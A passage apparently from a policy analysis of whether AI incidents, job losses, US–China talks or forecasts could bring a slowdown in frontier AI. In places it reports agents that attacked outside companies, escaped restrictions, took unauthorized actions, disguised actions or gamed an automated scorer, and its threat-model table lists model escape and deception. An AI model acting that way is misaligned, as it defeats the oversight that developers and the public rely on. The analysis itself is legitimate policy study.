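Lichtenberg suggests that the public was also more receptive, because opinion had turned against data centers in February and March. Another possible explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right or how long people will care.

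Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei published his call to slow down four days after Coxon's post. But the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, did not act before the election.

### Which changes the incidents caused

Several of the changes that followed the incidents had started before them or had other causes.

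| Change | Date | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI freezes research and pauses some training | July–August | Strong: OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack |
| AI company employees ask for tools to pace development | July | Partial: campaigners had already been working toward it |
| Voluntary federal review of new models | Early August | Weak: Trump had ordered it in June |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | August 7 | Weak: tests of the model's abilities prompted it |
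| Executives call for slower progress | September 12 | Partial: Amodei cited the attack and AI's role in building AI |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Late September | Strong: its internet restrictions had failed |
| Trump announces a task force on AI | October 4 | Unclear |
| California sues OpenAI | November 16 | Strong: the suit concerns the attack |
| Anthropic delays its next model | November 30 | Weak: Amodei said no security incident prompted it |

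Even OpenAI's August measures had more than one cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and its existing safety framework required it to slow development in that case. Altman said that no single event was decisive and that the decision came from accumulated research observations, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI would therefore probably have slowed Astra even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face, though it might not have frozen so much other research.

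The cause of the September pause is easier to trace. OpenAI had written a safety case that assumed the model could not reach the live internet. When an agent reached it, the company could hardly argue that the case still held. Because the framework and the safety case both existed before anything went wrong, it was harder for OpenAI to explain the problem away.

The incidents also changed the debate in Congress, but it is harder to say by how much. The House bill that added emergency powers in July came two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, so its sponsors had probably already written most of it. Polls from February and September show little sign that the incidents changed public opinion on the pace of AI.

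### What kind of event would do more?

People who expect a future event to bring about a slowdown have very different events in mind. An event is more likely to cause a slowdown if the public can see it, investigators can tie it to frontier AI, and the obvious remedy is to slow development. Few of the events people usually suggest meet all three conditions.

| Possible trigger | Visibility | Attribution to frontier AI | Policy it would favor |
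|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack planned with AI | Very high | Slow and disputed | Release approval, limits on open models |
| Major infrastructure failure | Very high | Slow, unless AI ran the system | Security standards |
| Model escaping its developer's control | Low, unless it does damage | Clear if the records survive | Halts on specific models, rules for internal use |
| Proof that a model deceives its developer | Low | Clear to specialists | Outside testing, delayed releases |
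| AI taking over most AI research | Low | Clear inside the company | Limits on capability growth |
| Breakthrough by a rival country | High | Clear | Faster development, possibly talks |

A mass-casualty attack planned with AI would create the most pressure to act, but not necessarily to slow AI. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, Congress tightened the rules the next year on who could hold dangerous germs. But the government also spent far more on biodefense research, so more laboratories worked with those germs. After such an attack, officials might similarly restrict what the public could ask a model while paying companies to build stronger models for defense.

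The government would probably respond to an infrastructure failure by regulating the infrastructure, even if AI were involved. The August 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory. An AI-related failure would be a stronger argument for a slowdown if the operator had followed every rule and still could not control the model.

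Proof of deception has had limited effects so far. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of failures on honesty, then moved on to the next version. Developers can easily treat deception as a defect that more training will fix.

If AI took over most AI research, a limit on the pace of development would be the natural response. But the public wouldn't see it happen on any single day, and companies might disclose it late or not at all. A rival's breakthrough would be obvious, but it would probably speed up development. About five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

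A model that escaped its developer's control and did serious, visible damage would probably do the most to bring about a slowdown, because a software patch would be a less convincing response. In the Hugging Face attack, a model escaped but didn't do that kind of damage. Job losses could also build pressure for a slowdown, but more gradually.

### The case against counting on warning shots

Sceptics think people will get used to AI incidents. Fortune's AI reporter called Coxon's post "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. OpenAI told AP that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which could make halts in training routine. But people were still paying attention in September, when Coxon drew a far larger audience than anyone who had resigned before him. OpenAI also paused that month after a much smaller incident than the one in July, so at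 least one company had become more sensitive to failures.

Blame may also fall on one company or on misuse. Computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response to Coxon and Hubinger *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Such anger could lead to a boycott or a lawsuit against Anthropic while its rivals continued as before. California's suit over Hugging Face names only OpenAI. But misuse is a poor explanation for the summer's incidents, because nobody told the agents to attack outside companies, and four developers reported similar behavior within about two months. With four developers involved, it is also harder to blame one careless laboratory, as the FDA mostly did after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

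A scare could also speed up military development, because an AI that can break into a well-defended company looks useful to any army. Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Advocates of a slowdown can reply that an army has little use for a weapon that ignores orders. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, which suggests that fear of losing control can lead governments to cooperate even while they are racing.

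A less familiar worry is that companies will stop reporting incidents. OpenAI's openness brought it a lawsuit and months of bad press. METR acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. The next warning shot might also go unnoticed, because agents that try to fool people might leave less evidence than the July agents, which were trying to fool an automated scorer.

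### What to write before the next incident

Campaigners had a request ready in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI in particular with the employees' letter. But the employees asked for help developing the tools to pace AI, so even the letter's supporters did not yet have a working limit for Congress to adopt.

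METR wants independent investigators to have guaranteed access after an incident. According to The Decoder, they could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behavior. OpenAI's late-May observations show why that search matters, because a law requiring a report within 72 hours does little if the people who see the first signs don't recognize them as an incident.

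OpenAI has also published a list of what it wants in a federal law. ABC News reported that the list includes common testing requirements, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. The company said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

The hardest parts of an industry-wide halt rule to draft are the conditions for starting and ending a halt. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, but that rule covers only OpenAI. An industry-wide rule would have to specify how serious an incident must be before other developers stop too, and who decides. It would also need a test for restarting, because without one developers could resume as soon as news coverage fades.

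## Could job losses lead to a slowdown?

Job losses could push governments to restrict AI, but they would probably restrict how employers use it rather than how developers train it. Young people are having more trouble getting hired for work that AI can do. But there has been no wave of layoffs, and Goldman Sachs economists don't expect AI to displace many more workers until after 2027.

Four things have to happen for job losses to cause a slowdown. AI has to displace workers, those workers have to blame AI, they have to organize or vote on it, and the policy they win has to slow frontier development. Even if, as an illustration, each step had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of all four happening would be only about 6%.

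### Has AI cost people their jobs?

National figures show little damage. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low despite weak hiring because the workforce is aging and immigration has fallen, so fewer people are looking for work. The unemployment rate, the best-known measure of the job market, is therefore a poor warning sign of a weak one.

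Layoffs are unusually rare. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, and the four-week average of new unemployment claims was at a record low in November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of Americans through June. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The researchers call these findings descriptive, since the gap shrinks when they account for education and some of it began before generative AI.

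Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found in government data that young workers' employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries, compared with about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% in 2008–09. But exposed industries also shed older workers in those downturns, which they don't seem to have done this time. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

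In most of the studies that find harm, it comes through hiring. Kaymak (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they were losing jobs faster. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported an estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of that shortfall.

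Companies blame AI for some layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up 71% from October, but the total for the year so far was down 41% (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of this year's to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). The yearly figure averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of all layoffs. The companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology firms (Inland News Today 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). If companies in many industries keep attributing layoffs to AI, more voters will know someone who lost a job in one.

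### Whom do workers blame?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but far fewer workers worry about losing their own. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Among people with jobs, 30% were concerned that AI might make theirs obsolete, up from 21%. In an Ipsos poll from the same month, almost 75% wanted the government to prevent job losses from AI, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Labow reported that about eight in ten adults wanted AI policy to make protecting workers a priority, with similar shares in both parties.

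These polls ask about the future, but research on past job losses suggests that people often blame foreigners for jobs lost to automation. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu found that Americans whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor limits on immigration, even after she accounted for the usual explanations of those views.

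In *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik showed people news stories about layoffs that differed only in the cause they gave, such as new technology, bad management or a move abroad. Support for import protection rose even among people who read that technology was responsible, although tariffs would not have saved those jobs.

Forecasts of job losses may have little political effect. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments that informed American workers about automation's effects on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

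A Spanish survey is more encouraging for supporters of a slowdown. Aina Gallego and colleagues found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022) that workers worried about technology were no more likely than others to want compensation such as higher benefits, but were more likely to want the government to slow technological change. The worried workers were a minority, though, since most workers thought new technology had been good for their workplace.

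AI may also be easier to blame than factory robots were, because chief executives talk about it so often. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that an executive can take more pride in attributing layoffs to AI than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic. The public could therefore blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. Companies are less willing to cite automation in official filings. New York began asking employers in 2025 whether automation was a reason for mass layoffs, and in roughly the first year none of about 160 companies said yes.

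If AI destroys jobs mainly by reducing hiring rather than through layoffs, people will find it harder to assign blame. Someone who loses a job may hear the reason from their employer, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a weak résumé.

### Votes and strikes

People exposed to automation vote differently. In 2021, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people in 13 western European countries were more likely to support the radical right if they were more vulnerable to industrial robots. Support for the radical left also rose, but much less. In the United States, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the preceding years.

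These votes did not produce limits on robots, because the candidates who gained from them campaigned mainly on immigration and trade. Trump has sometimes opposed automation. In December 2024, he sided with dockworkers against automated ports, saying the savings were not worth the harm to workers. But as president, he has tried to speed up AI.

AI may also have less effect on elections than competition from Chinese imports did. Imports hit particular factory towns, but the office and clerical jobs most exposed to AI are spread fairly evenly around the country, according to Brookings. Displaced workers may find other jobs nearby, and few members of Congress will represent a district where AI has wiped out the main employer.

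Unions have won more specific restrictions than voters have:

- Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their contract stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves.
- Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment.
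- The Teamsters union persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Texas, where companies have concentrated their driverless trucks, has no such requirement.

None of these campaigns tried to stop anyone from developing better AI. The writers' union came closest when it reserved the right to argue that studios could not use its members' scripts for training.

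Unions sometimes accept new machines in return for money. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers mechanize the ports in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Most workers exposed to AI have no union to make such a deal, since only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to one.

### What workers and politicians ask for

Most proposals to protect jobs would leave frontier training alone.

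| Demand | Example | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI layoffs | Hawley and Warner's 2025 bill | None |
| Taxes on automation | Sanders's "robot tax" | Indirect, through lower sales |
| Retraining or new public jobs | Trump's 2025 AI plan; Sperling's jobs proposal | None |
| Limits on use | Union contracts; human-driver bills | Indirect, through lower sales |
| A halt to development | Sanders's data center moratorium | Direct, by limiting new computing capacity |

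Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports could make it easier to blame AI for job losses, but they could also show that AI had replaced fewer people than voters feared. A separate testing bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal includes serious damage to labor markets among the harms it covers. That could give regulators a reason to examine a model's effects on jobs before release, but the bill would not require them to block a model because of those effects.

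In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk. Their report proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and a requirement that companies share profits with employees. Sanders's proposed data center moratorium is the main proposal that connects jobs to frontier development, because its conditions for resuming construction include labor protections.

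A moderate tax on automation could offset a tax advantage that machines already have over workers in the United States. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the country taxed labor at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%. A tax on automation would make AI more expensive for employers and leave developers with less revenue for training, but the loss would have to be large to delay a leading company's next model.

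Retraining has support in both parties because it is compatible with building AI quickly. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for retraining workers displaced by AI, alongside measures to speed up data centers. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, Irwin and Brown reported. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs.

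Stopping frontier training would be a poor way to save jobs. If Amodei is right that businesses use only a small part of what AI already offers, employers could keep replacing workers with today's models for years. People who mainly want to protect jobs should therefore prefer limits on how AI is used, while people who fear losing control of a future model should prefer limits on training. An alliance between the two groups could break up over which limits to demand first.

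### How large and how sudden?

In October, a Goldman Sachs economist estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. That would be about 15 million Americans. The effect on unemployment depends on how fast they lose their jobs and how long they take to find others:

extra unemployment rate = (workers displaced per month × months out of work) ÷ labor force

Suppose, for illustration, that each displaced worker is out of work for six months. If 15 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher. If the same losses happened over two years, the rate would be about 2.2 points higher, and monthly layoffs would rise by almost 40%. The slower losses might get little attention in national politics.

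Amodei predicted something much worse in May 2025, when he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. On the same assumptions, reaching 10% would take about 1.7 million displaced workers a month, which is more than all current monthly layoffs. Losses on that scale would force Congress to act, but it might send people money rather than slow AI, because that is quicker than agreeing on what to restrict. In 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed unemployment from 3.5% to almost 15% within two months, Congress responded in March with a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion.

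Governments can take far longer to address the cause of job losses. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and American manufacturers cut millions of jobs over the following decade. The United States did not impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018.

AI's effect on jobs will probably build up gradually too. The labor economist Guy Berger expects changes over years and probably decades, with occasional rapid shifts in individual occupations (Berger 2026, *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). Brookings cites Census Bureau data showing that fewer than one-fifth of firms used AI. Offices have to reorganize their work around a new model, whereas AI developers can use one in their own research almost immediately.

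A backlash over jobs may come too late to address safety concerns. Amodei warned that AI agents might take over the internet by September 2027, and Goldman expects the job market to hold up until the end of 2027. If both are right, dangerous systems will arrive before mass layoffs. If the danger is further off than Amodei thinks, job losses will have more time to build support for limits on AI.

A recession could bring the layoffs forward. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs fell during four recessions since the early 1980s and did not recover afterwards. Goldman also expects AI to displace workers faster in a downturn. Voters would then have more reason to demand limits on AI, but politicians would be reluctant to stop data center construction while other investment was falling. Frontier training might slow if investors stopped paying for it, but that would not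 be a deliberate slowdown.

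## Would the United States and China agree to slow down?

The United States and China will probably not agree to slow frontier AI while Donald Trump is president, though narrower deals on dangerous uses and testing look possible. In September 2026, the two governments set up regular talks on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has offered to limit its own AI development.

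### The China objection

Rivalry with China comes up in most Washington arguments against slowing down. Speaker Mike Johnson cited it in opposing a moratorium. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China, Roll Call reported. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

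The objection is politically powerful because people can accept every warning about AI and still raise it. It combines three claims: China would keep going if the United States slowed, it would then take the lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why anyone assumes the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

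Politicians also have to think about blame. Voters would blame Congress if it slowed AI and China then took the lead, but if both countries raced and something went wrong, several companies and two governments would share the blame. A senator who wants to avoid blame may therefore prefer racing, even if the two dangers look equally bad.

Taken literally, the objection applies only to slowing down alone, so it should make a deal with China more attractive. But Trump rejects that too. In the same UN speech, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If China agreed to slow down, he would lose his best argument against doing so, but he might still refuse.

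### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to AI.

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit two days after Trump's UN speech. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had already discussed AI alongside their trade negotiations. At the White House, Xi said the two biggest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The visit produced the regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS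 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, except for its name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about AI that far exceeds human ability. Both texts mention "risks and benefits" but not the pace of development.

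In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert. Such channels can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

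Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But taking part could mean choosing each target or approving a whole operation in advance, which would give humans much less control.

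The leaders still disagreed about rules. On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) had seen "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement. The autumn's meetings made an agreement a little more likely, but the two governments have announced no limits on which models either country can build.

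### What Beijing wants

China's official position is more favorable to international rules than Trump's. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, calls for keeping AI under human control and opposes using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. Both times, China combined safety with a demand for wider access to the technology.

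Chinese regulators' AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks, but it is voluntary. The main binding rules require security reviews for public-facing chatbots and labels on AI-generated content, but they don't limit how large a model a company may train. Meanwhile, the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

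China's commerce ministry reacted angrily to the American executives' call to slow down, attacking Amodei's September essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the attack partly to the essay's other requests. The essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centers abroad. To Beijing, a slowdown plan that also denies China chips looks like a way for the United States to stay ahead.

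Some Chinese researchers share that suspicion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his programming work within a year and was unhappy about it, but he saw no point in holding back because other companies would carry on, which is the China objection from the Chinese side. He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

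Outsiders know little about what China's leaders think in private, because the Politburo doesn't publish its debates. A phrase like "human control" could reflect real fear or just a wish to look responsible. Nor can outsiders tell whether Xi expects superintelligence soon or sees AI mainly as a tool for industry. If he sees it as a tool, he might give up little by accepting a limit on self-improving AI, but he would have no strong reason to let foreign inspectors in to verify it. The best evidence that he is serious would be China limiting one of its own training runs.

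### How a small lead changes the incentives

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If the gap is still about that size, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the best Chinese models can complete tasks about 30% as long as the best American ones.

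A lead of seven months allows only a short slowdown. If every American developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay and China kept its pace, about a fifth of the lead would be gone. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants would use up all of it. He therefore wants chip controls to protect the lead while American companies slow down. But the better those controls work, the less China gains by signing an agreement that keeps it behind.

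*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to get an agreement that binds both countries. So far, Washington has been inconsistent in restricting chip sales. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip in December 2025, then tightened chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. The restrictions would be more useful as leverage if the administration said what China could do to get them lifted.

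Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. China has refused to join talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

The two countries may also disagree about what kind of limit to adopt. A shared speed limit would keep the leader ahead, while a shared ceiling on capability would let the other country catch up. The United States, which is ahead, should therefore prefer a speed limit like Amodei's, and China should prefer a ceiling, which is closer to what OpenAI has proposed. This choice matters less when the gap is small, so a narrow American lead could make a joint agreement easier to negotiate, even though it makes it riskier for the United States to slow down alone.

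### Amodei's three levels of agreement

The levels of agreement Amodei describes range from banning a few dangerous uses of AI to limiting how fast AI can improve itself, and only the last would clearly slow frontier development.

| Level | What exists already | Main obstacle | Political chance by January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow dangerous uses | Both countries have joined the treaty banning biological weapons | Openly published models | Good for a joint statement, lower for enforcement |
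| Test models before release | Both governments review some models at home | Secret tests, and Trump's dislike of global bodies | Good for sharing methods, poor for a shared requirement |
| Limit the speed of self-improvement | Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Access to companies' internal research | Very low |

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would require each government to give up almost nothing, since both have already promised not to make such weapons. However, ABC News reported that Amodei's version would also cover companies that let their users make them with AI. China's developers would find this hardest to comply with, because they publish many of their best models openly, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The two governments could avoid the problem by leaving open models out of a joint statement.

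The two governments have at least agreed to compare their methods for testing AI. Requiring the same tests would be much harder, because the American government's cyber tests are classified and it won't want to show China which attacks worry it most. Amodei suggests a global standards body might run the tests, but Trump opposes global control of AI, and the United States would be unlikely to accept an organization that China had designed.

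Amodei argues that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" because progress would still be fairly fast. He doubts a halt is possible, and wrote in an essay earlier in 2026 that he couldn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop. The simplest speed limit to negotiate would be a fixed wait like Anthropic's, because the two countries wouldn't have to agree on how to measure capability. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

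Some scientists in both countries already support something stricter. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But scientists can't commit their governments. A US president who opposes a domestic speed limit is very unlikely to negotiate one with China, so an agreement probably has to wait for a new president or for an incident that frightens both governments.

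### Does China have to agree first?

The argument for waiting is often put in terms of game theory, as in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). Suppose each government's first choice is to race while the other slows, followed by both slowing, then both racing, and finally slowing alone. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would rather slow down together. On this view, an American law that took effect before a deal would also give away something Washington could have traded.

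The ranking changes if leaders come to fear their own AI more than their rival's. Each side would then most want both to slow down, but mistrust would stop them. Talks and inspections are much more useful in that situation, because each side would slow down if it believed the other would.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar don't think the United States has to wait for an international agreement. Their bill would pause advanced AI at home while officials sought one. Sanders argues that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them go further. An American model would be just as dangerous if China was building one too. Sanders has also urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban on superintelligence.

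There is also a strategic argument for the United States to slow down first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would also slow China. The crucial question is by how much. If half of China's progress depended on American work (an invented figure), China would take about 14 months to close a seven-month gap during an American halt, instead of seven. That would allow a halt of several months, but not one that lasted until China agreed.

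Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, takes a middle position. Roll Call quoted him calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such a call from a member of that committee suggests that someone can be wary of China and still want a deal with it.

One country's decision to stop first has led to an agreement before, but the other country secretly broke it. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. An AI agreement might fail the same way. Large AI data centers are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need huge amounts of power and large numbers of chips, which inspectors could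 count, but better training methods are easy to hide.

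## How likely do forecasters and prediction markets think a slowdown is?

Traders on one prediction market gave an international pause on large training runs about a 5% chance by January 2028, and another small group gave a binding moratorium a 23% chance by the end of 2033. Forecasts of a pause by a single company have ranged from 0.1% to 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in what counted as a pause and when people made the forecast. Some of the market prices depend on fewer than ten traders.

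On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests a 40% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users instead of running a market. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it resolves as Yes or No.

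### Pauses by companies

In March 2024, Metaculus users began forecasting whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The combined forecast in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) was 2.5% in 2025, from 85 people. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* used the same question but specified that a pause of any length would count. Its price was 4% in February 2025, with 59 traders, and 12% at another point, with 57.

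None of the three companies announced such a pause in time, and the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.1% by about October 2025. jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) had earlier asked, in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, whether the same companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. That question resolved No for all three.

Kalshi's contract is much easier to satisfy. Under Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The current version runs until January 1, 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026) listed the price at 10% on June 3, 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% later that month.

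By early September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) gave a narrower account, in which the company paused only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and soon resumed most of them. Either version seems to satisfy Kalshi's terms, but neither would have satisfied Metaculus's. OpenAI's pause in late September, which covered all training of its most capable models, might have satisfied Metaculus's terms if it had come nine months earlier.

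On October 10, Polymarket posted that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) warned investors that a pause of any length would hit chip suppliers first. But a partial pause like the one in the summer would hardly affect suppliers, because Anthropic could use the same chips for other work. Some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still paused at the start of September, so traders may have disagreed about whether a pause was already under way.

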